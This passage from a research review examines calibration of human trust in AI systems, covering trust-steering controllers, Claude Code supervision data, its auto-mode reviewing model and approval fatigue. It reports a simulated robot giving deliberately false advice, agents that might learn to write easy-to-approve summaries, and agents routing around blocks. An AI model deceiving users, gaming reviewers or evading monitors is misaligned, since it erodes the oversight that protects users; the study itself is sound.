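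Akash and colleagues also noticed that the controller sometimes changed transparency rapidly from one building to the next. They had fitted the model only to missions with fixed transparency, so it does not include the effect of such switching on people.

### Intervening when trust is very low or very high

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026; first released in 2025) used a simpler controller. Participants answered 30 questions. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then made a final choice. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some were laypeople answering school science questions, and others were doctors diagnosing patients from lists of symptoms.

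The researchers looked at questions where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. A person's trust after one question predicted their mistakes on the next. Doctors with high trust accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

Across the three settings, the correlation between trust and switching to the AI's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations were calculated from averages at each level of trust, so they overstate how well trust predicts any one decision. Trust may also not be the only cause of switching, since someone who knows little science might both trust the AI more and have less reason to defend their own answer.

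Srinivasan and Thomason then added an explanation supporting the AI's answer when trust was below 5, and a counter-explanation, giving one or two reasons the answer might be wrong, when trust was above 8. The table gives the changes at those moments, compared with people who saw no explanations. Total inappropriate reliance is the rate of overreliance plus the rate of underreliance.

| | Trust below 5: supporting explanation | Trust above 8: counter-explanation |
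|---|---|---|
| Targeted error | underreliance down 13–31% | overreliance down 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | down 9–38% | down 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | up 10–19% | up 8–20% |

Using both interventions in the same session combined their benefits. Showing explanations all the time worked less well. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate, and constant counter-explanations made high-trust users less accurate when the AI was overconfident.

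A 10-second pause before people could answer also reduced overreliance when trust was high, but a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help when trust was low.

The comparison at moments of low or high trust is not perfectly fair. People were randomly assigned to receive the interventions or not, but earlier interventions could have influenced whose trust later fell below 5 or rose above 8. Reassuringly, the group with both interventions also did best across all disagreements, regardless of people's trust.

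A smaller test used a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had 30 participants in each group answer science questions. When trust was very low or very high, the interventions raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8%. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

The participants learned the right answer after every question, which rarely happens at work. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people did not significantly adjust their reliance on language models to the models' ability unless they received such feedback. Reliance was also often high from the start, at 83% in one experiment. Without feedback, many users might stay above the threshold of 8 and constantly see counter-explanations, which worked least well when they were always shown.

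### Estimating trust without asking

Few people would rate their trust after every answer from a chatbot. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried five ways of estimating it from the history of a session, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five questions. The best estimate had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. None was good at spotting moments of very low or very high trust. They all scored 0.5 or less on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment without a false alarm.

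Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, judged trust from people's choices instead of estimating a trust level. Their participants flew a simulated drone over roads and, at each checkpoint, either let the drone look for potholes or inspected the image themselves. Okamura and Yamada assumed that people who chose the drone thought it was better at the task than they were. If the drone was worse, the choice counted as overtrust. Inspecting the image themselves when the drone was better counted as undertrust, though the experiment tested only overtrust.

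The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in a storm, while participants who inspected images themselves were right 80% to 90% of the time in either weather. The system warned participants who chose the drone during the storm if they had also done so at one of the previous two checkpoints. The researchers compared four warnings with no warning among 116 people.

| Warning | Chose manual inspection, good weather | Chose manual inspection, storm |
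|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
| Written message that the choice might be a bad idea | 17% | 63% |
| Cartoon drone with eyes | 20% | 37% |

A gauge on the screen always showed the drone's reliability, yet people without warnings hardly changed their behaviour. The written message worked best, perhaps because it was the only warning to mention the choice. It also helped people distinguish roads with potholes from those without. Overall accuracy in the storm was 72% with the message and 60% without a warning, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups.

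A user's choice may not reflect their trust. The researchers expected automatic inspection to take 10 seconds and manual inspection 15, and participants had a time limit. A participant who chose automatic inspection to finish in time would have appeared to trust the drone too much. Okamura and Yamada suggest adding a factor for such preferences, but a designer would have to measure it for each task.

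Their method also reacts only after two bad choices. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, Kaneko and Yamada (2024) tried to predict overtrust one step ahead using a structural equation model. This kind of model represents assumed causes as arrows between variables, including some, like trust, that are not measured directly. Their model links the AI's performance, the person's performance, trust, reliance and warnings at one step to overtrust or undertrust at the next.

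On the drone data, the model was right 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the best of three standard forecasting methods. It raised no false alarms about overtrust but missed 28% of overtrust cases. In a second experiment, 49 people watched driving videos and pressed a key whenever they would have taken over from the automation. The model was right 98% of the time in this experiment, compared with 85%.

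These results are probably too optimistic, because Kaneko and Yamada checked the drone predictions on the data they had used to build the model. The experiments also determined when the AI became worse than a person, which is when overtrust became possible. The structural model included the AI's performance, whereas the standard methods used only the past values of a single series. Part of the structural model's advantage may therefore come from having information about the storm.

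Overtrust in Kaneko and Yamada's drone task rises and falls every 15 steps on their chart. They explain that this pattern, which could easily be mistaken for a trust cycle, comes from how they enlarged the data set.

In the threshold model that Jeevanandam and Jain fitted to drivers, trust, perceived risk and mental workload each follow an equation of the same form. For trust it is

trust(k + 1) = a trust(k) + b complexity(k) + c,

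where k counts seconds and complexity is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. Among the drivers whom the model fitted well, a was close to 1 for trust, so trust changed slowly, while perceived risk tended to change fastest. Workload affected the on-off decision for only one driver, probably because the drivers had no second task to keep them busy.

An estimate of a driver's trust needs to be compared with that driver's threshold for switching the automation off. Jeevanandam and Jain imagine one driver with trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, and another with trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. The first is much further from switching the automation off, so the car should ask that driver to take over earlier than the second. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it.

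The drone warnings react to a mistake, the structural predictor tries to anticipate it, and the driving model describes how close an individual is to changing mode. Of the three, only Okamura and Yamada's method intervened in people's choices. Azevedo-Sa et al. (2020) tested interventions in driving, encouraging drivers who undertrusted the automation and warning those who overtrusted it. This shortened the average period of miscalibrated trust by about 40%.

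### When the correction goes too far

A controller brings its own gain and delay, so it can oscillate like any other feedback loop. Suppose the target for trust is 70 on a scale of 100, and a user's trust has been at 90 for two steps. At each step, the controller tries to remove a fraction c of the gap, but its estimate is one step old. To keep the arithmetic simple, nothing else affects trust:

next trust = present trust − c × (previous trust − 70).

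These invented numbers show the result for three strengths of correction.

| Step | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 85 | 80 | 70 |
| 2 | 80 | 70 | 50 |
| 3 | 76 | 65 | 50 |
| 4 | 74 | 65 | 70 |
| 5 | 72 | 68 | 90 |
| 6 | 71 | 70 | 90 |

With c = 1, the first correction brings trust to the target of 70. But the controller still uses the old estimate of 90, so it subtracts another 20 points. Trust then swings from 50 to 90 and back every six steps for as long as the controller runs, although the AI's ability never changes. With an up-to-date estimate, the same correction would have brought trust to 70 in one step and kept it there.

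Srinivasan and Thomason's system does nothing while trust is between 5 and 8 out of 10. If the controller in the example also did nothing while trust was between 50 and 80, the cycle with c = 1 would stop, but trust would settle at 50 instead of 70. If the controller's estimates were two steps old, trust would keep swinging even with this range.

Noisy estimates cause a different problem. Suppose the estimates are up to date but have random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points. A controller with c = 1 passes the whole error on, so trust varies around the target by 15 points. With c = 0.25, it varies by about 6 points. The movement is irregular, not a true cycle, but the user would still get warnings and encouragement in turn for no good reason. Errors this large are plausible. Even the best of Srinivasan and Thomason's estimates, with a correlation of 0.51, would leave errors 86%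 as large as those from assuming everyone always has average trust.

*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) reports a delay of this kind in a working system. Fifteen people used a chatbot for legal, financial or hiring tasks while software compared an estimate of their trust with an estimate of the chatbot's trustworthiness. A hidden observer sometimes introduced flaws into the answers. The software lowered the trustworthiness estimate before the participant had seen the flawed answer, but could update the trust estimate only afterwards.

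In one session, a flaw reduced estimated trustworthiness to 0.49 while estimated trust stayed at 0.88, which the software recorded as severe overtrust. One step later, after the participant had seen the answer, estimated trust fell to 0.65. Much of the apparent overtrust came from the order in which the software updated its estimates. A strong correction before the second update would have lowered trust that was about to fall anyway.

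The chatbot's standard warnings were too weak to do this. When shown alone, they left estimated trust unchanged in 21 of 26 cases of overtrust. Corrected answers closed the gap between estimated trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness score in all six cases of overtrust, but mainly because a correction automatically raised that score. In three of the six, the user's estimated trust also rose. A designer who saw how little the warnings did might strengthen them, which would increase the feedback loop's gain without removing its delay.

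None of these experiments tested whether trust stays stable over long use. Srinivasan and Thomason's sessions had 30 questions and took roughly 15 to 20 minutes, and people in Akash and colleagues' experiments searched 45 buildings. Ding and colleagues recorded about ten steps per session. Okamura and Yamada's test lasted at most eight and a half minutes, and they did not examine whether warned users went back to the drone once it was reliable again. They acknowledge that their method does not guarantee convergence in behaviour and suggest using control theory to improve it. Jeevanandam and Jain assumed stability by accepting only stable equations when they fitted their models.

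Existing data could provide a first check. Srinivasan and Thomason have up to 30 trust ratings from each person, with and without interventions. If the interventions caused overshooting, trust should cross from one extreme to the other more often in the groups that received them. The published results cover reliance and accuracy but not how trust moved after each intervention.

### Steering trust and manipulating users

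A system that estimates people's trust to change it may also manipulate them. A company could use the same methods to reassure doubtful customers and keep them using a poor product. The usual reply is that these systems target accuracy rather than more use. Srinivasan and Thomason's interventions encourage doubt as well as acceptance, and Akash and colleagues' controller is designed for correct and quick decisions, whether or not people follow the robot. Srinivasan and Thomason also reject misrepresenting the AI's beliefs and recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

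A system with a good goal can still use bad methods, however. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot advising a person whether to wear protective gear. The robot's only goals were to keep the person safe and finish the mission quickly. In one version, the simulated person tended to do the opposite of the robot's advice when trust was low. The robot's best strategy was then to give false advice, so that the person would do the right thing by disobeying. To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for gaining trust, weighted most heavily early in the mission.

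The robot's manipulation appeared only under the simulation's unusual assumption about people. Still, the simulation shows that a system aiming for good decisions can deceive the person making them. Adding a reward for trust is also risky, because a system could earn the reward by merely seeming reliable.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter standard from research on trust in automation, which counts trust as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this standard, it matters how a person's trust reached the right level. A counter-explanation that points to a real weakness in a diagnosis gives a doctor evidence. Srinivasan and Thomason's message that the AI was thinking gave no evidence, because the AI was doing no extra reasoning. Their supporting explanations are harder to judge, because the researchers asked a language model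 to argue convincingly for each possible answer, including the wrong ones.

Ding and colleagues' chatbot failed this standard by accident. The software took its starting estimate of trustworthiness, 0.925, from the language model's score on a general knowledge test. Every participant therefore began below the target and saw the undertrust message, which said they could rely on the system. The software had no evidence yet of how well the chatbot did legal, financial or hiring work.

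## Coding agents: how approvals and interruptions change with experience

The controllers in the previous section had to estimate trust from one short session, but developers use coding agents for months and repeatedly decide how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records of these decisions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. As people gained experience, they let the agent work without approval more often but also interrupted it more often.

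### Three ways to supervise an agent

Claude Code originally asked the user to accept or reject each action before it changed a file or ran a command on their computer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Users could also turn on full automatic approval, which let the agent act without asking. They could still interrupt it while it was working. Anthropic counts interruptions per turn. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes, the agent asks a question or the user stops it. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

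Developers can check a coding agent by deciding whether to approve an action beforehand or by interrupting the agent while it works. They can also read the finished code, but measures of approval and interruption don't capture this.

### Why both can rise

Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

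Users who approve each action seldom need to interrupt the agent, because they can stop it by rejecting its next request. Once they turn approvals off, they can stop it only by interrupting. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving individual actions to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

This switch could account for the whole rise only if people interrupted 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in automatic ones. This rough calculation assumes that every session has the same number of turns, that the 9% belongs to the users who run 40% of sessions automatically, and that people don't change how often they interrupt within a mode. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so something else probably contributed.

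Longer turns are one possible explanation for the increase in interruptions. If the chance of an interruption in any given minute stayed the same, making turns 84% longer would raise the share of turns interrupted from 5% to 9%, even if users watched no more closely than before.

Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, the user had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. The rising rate is reasonable evidence that experienced users are present while the agent works, but we can infer little from it about how many errors they miss.

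### Who reaches 750 sessions

The figures for automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

Selection of this kind could produce the whole trend. Imagine 1,000 new users, of whom 200 always use automatic approval and 800 never do. If 120 of the users with automatic approval and 180 of the others are still active after 750 sessions, the share of automatic sessions has doubled from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their approval setting. People who gave up on the agent after a bad failure would be missing from the later figures, so the data can't show whether users get locked into disuse.

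The trend also partly reflects the product's default of manual approval, which made newcomers who had always wanted automation look cautious until they found the setting for it. Users are also giving Claude Code more complex and more valuable work, according to Anthropic's economic research, and that work may need more correction along the way.

The effect of better models is harder to separate from that of growing trust. Anthropic notes that the longest turns grew smoothly through several model releases, whereas better models alone should have produced jumps. But the company also improves the product daily, which could produce equally smooth growth. Among its own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. If people step in less because the agent fails less, their reliance is following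 a real change in the system, as in a forced swing.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. This differs from trust, because a tired user may approve a command without reading it while still expecting the agent to make mistakes.

It is also easy to understand. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes ten seconds, a careful user would spend almost 28 hours reading for each dangerous request.

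According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Overreliance requires accepting something that is wrong, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove it. For example, if 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, two users could both approve 97% of the requests while one rejects all 10 dangerous ones and 20 that seem unnecessary, and the other rejects 30 at random, stopping on average 0.3 of the dangerous ones.

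Anthropic suspects that users approve requests reflexively, partly because the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. But a plan is often worth changing even if nothing in it is dangerous, so a higher rejection rate for plans is unsurprising. Measuring overreliance requires knowing which requests users should have refused.

### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic arranged such a test before it changed the default. The test compared manual approval with auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions. Auto mode is more cautious than full automatic approval, which has no such review.

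Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. For most other actions, a reviewing model looks at the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action. A quick filter first flags suspicious actions, and the model then reasons about those more carefully. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to the user.

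For the comparison, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which gives the full breakdown:

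| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode stopped alone.

The testers relied on the agent too much in the ordinary sense, since they approved 910 commands they should have refused. But they were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so developers protecting a real database might refuse more such commands.

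Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. People who click through requests quickly reach the fiftieth sooner, so the later group may include more testers who were careless from the start.

Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is in either mode.

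On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The evidence supports this change for people who were approving nearly everything unread. Anthropic's engineers had earlier conceded that auto mode could be worse for someone who examines each action. The version they tested missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from the company's own work, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approvals do not make people behave safely, but notes that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers.

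The new default also takes away a source of evidence about the agent. A user who reads permission requests sometimes sees the agent attempt something foolish, which serves as a warning before any harm is done. In auto mode, the agent often finds another route after a block without involving the user. People may therefore see fewer near misses and trust the agent more, even if it attempts as many dangerous actions as before. Blocking those actions is still worth much more than the warnings were.

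The change also makes later measurements harder to interpret. A jump in automatic sessions after August 2026 would mostly reflect Anthropic's decision, but an analyst could easily mistake it for a sudden rise in trust.

### Following the agent's judgement

Permission requests cover single actions. A developer or analyst also makes larger choices about how to do the work, and automatic review of dangerous commands doesn't check those choices.

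*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reported a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of what causes what. Each used Claude Code to judge whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme. The work involved four analytical decisions, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent.

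Both options in each decision were defensible, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, adds that the agent had a hidden instruction to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even people who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

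The agent's preference about the final recommendation, also randomly assigned, had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices shaped the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

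When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, warns that asking people how much they relied on AI therefore gives an incomplete picture of its influence. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that neither lower trust in AI nor experience or expertise reliably protected people from this influence. Stated trust also predicted behaviour poorly in the robot evacuations.

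None of this was overreliance by the usual definition, because neither option was wrong. Working with the agent may even have improved the analyses. According to the same Chinese report, 6% of analyses done with AI had serious flaws, compared with 55% of those done without it. But people gave up part of their own judgement, and because a defensible choice produces no visible failure, nothing would later prompt them to take it back.

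People sometimes go along with an agent instead of interrupting it because they can't think of a different approach to suggest. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), users of a data-analysis agent rarely proposed a specific alternative method when asked what they would try next.

### Finishing more and understanding less

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company spend 30 minutes on a task from a real hiring process. The participants used Claude through a coding tool to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The data did not record who had left, so they needed a proxy for leaving. Without guidance, the agent tended to construct the proxy from the same measurements it then used for prediction. This was circular, so an accuracy of 90% or more did not show that the model could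 predict who would leave.

Two researchers rated how much of the decision-making each person kept. People who kept more tended to finish less of the task (a correlation of −0.59) but understand the result better (0.73). Those who let the agent build the model completed 68% of the required work on average, while those who steered it by hand completed 27%.

Ma and colleagues say that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the difference was small. Notebooks from people who delegated earned 52% of the available points for validity, compared with 62% for people who steered. The difference in validity between participants with high and low understanding was not statistically significant. Of the 15 notebooks that contained a model, 11 were circular, including four by people with relevant expertise. The study, which had 20 participants, gives fairly good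 reason to think that delegation reduces understanding under time pressure, but only weak evidence that it makes the work worse. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses.

Trust did not predict the quality of people's notebooks either, although those who started with more trust in AI finished more confident in their results (0.68). Novices also overestimated how involved they would be by about one level on a five-level scale.

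A circular model, like a hidden bug, may go unnoticed until someone tries to act on its predictions. A person who does not understand how the agent built the model will probably take longer to notice the flaw, so delegation could both increase the number of hidden errors and lengthen the delay in the trust loop.

### What averages by experience leave out

Anthropic's figures are consistent with users slowly delegating more and supervising differently. This shift may also be trust settling at a stable level, since Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off and sees signs that it already has among the most experienced users.

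The same averages could hide cycles. Suppose every new user approves actions automatically for two sessions out of ten, has a bad experience, and returns to manual approval for the other eight. With experience, the automatic period grows to four sessions out of ten. If users go through these cycles at different times, the average rises smoothly from 20% to 40%, just as it would if one user in five switched to automatic approval for good. Researchers would need individual users' histories to distinguish the two cases.

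*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) separates the effect of getting an algorithm's help once from the effect of having had it all along. In one of its models, the second effect includes a term proportional to 1 − ρ^(t − 1), where t is the decision number and ρ lies between 0 and 1. This term is zero at the first decision and grows with use, so an experiment that gives each person help only once would miss it.

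None of these studies follows the same users before and after a serious failure by their agent. Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions over time, so it could select people whose agent had deleted important files and compare their approvals, interruptions and choice of tasks in the weeks before and after. A period of caution followed by a gradual return to old habits would indicate recovery. To show a self-sustained cycle, the data would need to include users becoming careless enough to cause another failure, more than once, with the same model and default settings. Models and defaults change every few months, so a slow cycle might not have time to repeat under the same conditions. Researchers could also check the same data for early warning signs.

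## Detecting and damping a trust cycle in a deployed agent

A company that uses an AI agent can look for a trust cycle in its own records. Suppose a travel company's agent handles 2,000 refund requests a week. For each request, it proposes an action, such as paying or refusing the refund. Forty employees each review 50 of these actions a week, and they can accept an action at once, check it against the booking first, or override it. They also choose which complicated requests to give the agent and which to handle themselves. Managers want to know why staff alternate between accepting nearly every action for a few weeks and overriding many of them for a few weeks.

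Real users have described both halves of such a cycle. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One stopped examining an AI's work once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. These were two people recalling separate occasions, and it is unclear how long the second person stayed careful. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, describe a developer who goes through the whole cycle, but only as an illustration.

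### What to record

Acceptance is the easiest to measure, but a change in it can mean opposite things. Suppose staff accept 88% of the agent's actions in March and 95% in June. The table shows two ways this could happen, per 1,000 actions.

| | March | June, if staff check less | June, if the agent improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted | 860 of 900 | 890 of 900 | 944 of 970 |
| Wrong actions accepted | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
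| All actions accepted | 88% | 95% | 95% |

The number of wrong actions staff accept triples in one case and falls by more than two-thirds in the other. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis excluded studies from their review that measured only how often people agreed with an AI or switched to its answer.

The same ambiguity affects real data. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. People also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months.

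Yu and colleagues think that reviewers had become habituated. But better code would also attract fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study while nobody measured the quality of their code. Comparing the two halves can reveal drift but not a cycle, because someone who went through several swings could have the same average in both.

The travel company would therefore need to record:

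- whether each action in a random sample was right, according to an auditor with enough time to find out
- whether the employee checked the booking before deciding, and how long they looked at it
- every override, with the correction and the reason
- how difficult the request was, judged before anyone handles it
- which version of the model, instructions and tools the agent was using
- when staff learned of each error

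The time until a decision can include waiting as well as time spent looking. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the code waited longer in a queue. For overrides, *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes marking whether a person changed the agent's decision or only how the agent carried it out. An employee who rewrites a refund letter has not necessarily lost trust in the agent's decisions.

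A user who opens a booking to check it may also miss an error. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced a defect that passed the available tests. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. They either made only generic checks or misread evidence of the defect.

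Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI wears down the very skills that oversight requires. They propose several warning signs, or signatures, that a company could look for:

- Reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complex actions take no longer to review than simple ones.
- People disagree with the agent less often over time, or as its actions become more complex.
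- People don't ask for more information when the stakes rise.
- The agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers get tired.

These are proposals, and each sign has an innocent explanation. For example, reviews get shorter as people learn the job. At the travel company, shorter reviews would be worrying if staff were missing more of the errors that auditors found. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may adapt to whatever the company measures. An employee who knows that managers track review time can leave a booking open while doing something else.

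### Separating forced swings from self-sustained cycles

The agent's overall error rate can rise just because staff give it harder requests. Suppose it makes errors on 2% of simple requests and 20% of complicated ones. If the share of complicated requests rises from 10% to 50%, the overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 11%. Managers who looked only at the overall rate would conclude that the agent had got much worse.

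The company should therefore compare error rates within each kind of request, and also test the agent separately from the staff. Every week, the agent could process the same few hundred old requests with known answers. If its score drops and trust falls afterwards, the swing is forced. Keeping the same model version throughout would mean going without improvements.

If the agent's score stays level, the order of events can help identify a self-sustained cycle. In such a cycle, staff would first check less or delegate harder requests, and would become cautious only after hearing about the resulting errors.

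An experiment would give stronger evidence. For a random half of the staff, software could select which requests go to the agent and which actions someone checks, at fixed rates. Trust would then no longer affect what these people see, which is equivalent to setting k to zero in the worked example from the first section. A self-sustained cycle should die away in their trust ratings but continue in the other half's, while a forced swing should appear in both. The two halves would have to work separately, because people who hear about each other's errors would still share a feedback loop. This test follows from the model, and no company appears to have published one like it.

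The agent's ability can also depend on the staff. Mitchell and colleagues point out that if developers train an agent on people's approvals, tired reviewers may teach it to write confident summaries that are easy to approve. Keeping the model version fixed interrupts this loop too. If the swings then stop, training may have caused them rather than changes in how staff delegate.

### Testing for hysteresis

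The company can test for hysteresis without harming customers by giving staff a practice queue of old requests. It could lower the agent's accuracy in this queue by one percentage point a day from 98% to 80%, then raise it back at the same pace. The company would record the accuracy at which each person starts checking everything and the accuracy at which they stop.

Slow learning also produces a gap between those two points, so a gap does not prove hysteresis. Suppose an employee moves their trust a fifth of the way towards the agent's current accuracy each day, and checks everything whenever their trust is below 90%. Their trust lags about five points behind the agent's accuracy, so they start checking everything when accuracy has fallen to about 85% and stop when it has risen back to about 95%, even though they have a single threshold.

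If accuracy changes half as fast, the lag halves and the two points move to about 87.5% and 92.5%. With true hysteresis, part of the gap would remain no matter how slowly accuracy changed. The company should therefore run the test at two speeds, although the slower test would take 72 working days. Nobody seems to have tried this with people who review AI agents.

### How averages and smoothing mislead

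Averaging across people can hide a cycle completely if their cycles start at different times. In this example, four employees go through the same four-week cycle but start it in different weeks. The figures show the share of the agent's actions that each person accepts without checking.

| Week | Employee A | Employee B | Employee C | Employee D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
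| 2 | 70% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 70% | 50% | 70% |

The company should look for swings in each person's record before combining the records. It could also align them by the date each person learned of a serious error, but not by each person's lowest acceptance rate, because even random records would then show a dip and a recovery.

Smoothing random numbers creates waves. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky demonstrated this in a 1927 paper, later published in English as *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (Slutzky, 1937). He took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and added up every run of ten. The sums rose and fell in waves, and one stretch resembled an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877. As Mahon and Davies (2009) explain in *The Meaning of Slutsky*, the British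 statistician George Udny Yule discovered the effect independently, and it is now named after both men.

The waves appear because neighbouring sums share nine of their ten numbers, which gives them a correlation of 9/10. A few high numbers close together therefore raise many sums in a row.

Suppose an employee checks some of an agent's ten actions each day, and the daily counts are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, 8, 9, 7, 9, 3, 2, 3, 8 and 4. These are the first twenty digits of pi, which have no known rhythm. Their five-day averages are 2.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.6, 5.4, 5.0, 4.2, 5.4, 6.0, 6.4, 7.6, 7.2, 6.0, 4.8, 5.0 and 4.0. On a chart, the averages would look like a gradual loss of trust followed by a recovery.

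Using the raw daily numbers solves only part of the problem. Trust has inertia, so an unlucky run of errors can cause a slow swing without any feedback loop, much as Slutsky's sums produce swings from random numbers. The company should compare its records with those of simulated employees who have the same inertia and see errors in random order, but whose trust does not affect what they see. To be evidence of a feedback loop, the swings in the company's records would have to be more regular than the simulated ones.

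### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the swings are self-sustained, the company can weaken the loop in several places.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded autonomy | each error causes a smaller reaction (lower gain) | more rules to maintain | proposals |
| Faster feedback on errors | shorter delay | auditors' time | models |
| Running the agent in parallel | staff see how it performs while they aren't relying on it | paying for the work twice | models and a related choice experiment |
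| Minimum rate of random checks | errors come to light even when trust is high | time spent on mostly correct actions | models |
| Test items with known answers | staff keep looking for errors, and the company learns what they miss | reviewers' time; staff may learn to recognise the tests | laboratory experiments and airport data |
| Notice of model changes | staff know when old experience may no longer apply | too many notices, which people ignore | proposals |

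Lowering the gain would be the wrong treatment for a forced swing, because staff would then react more slowly when the agent really got worse.

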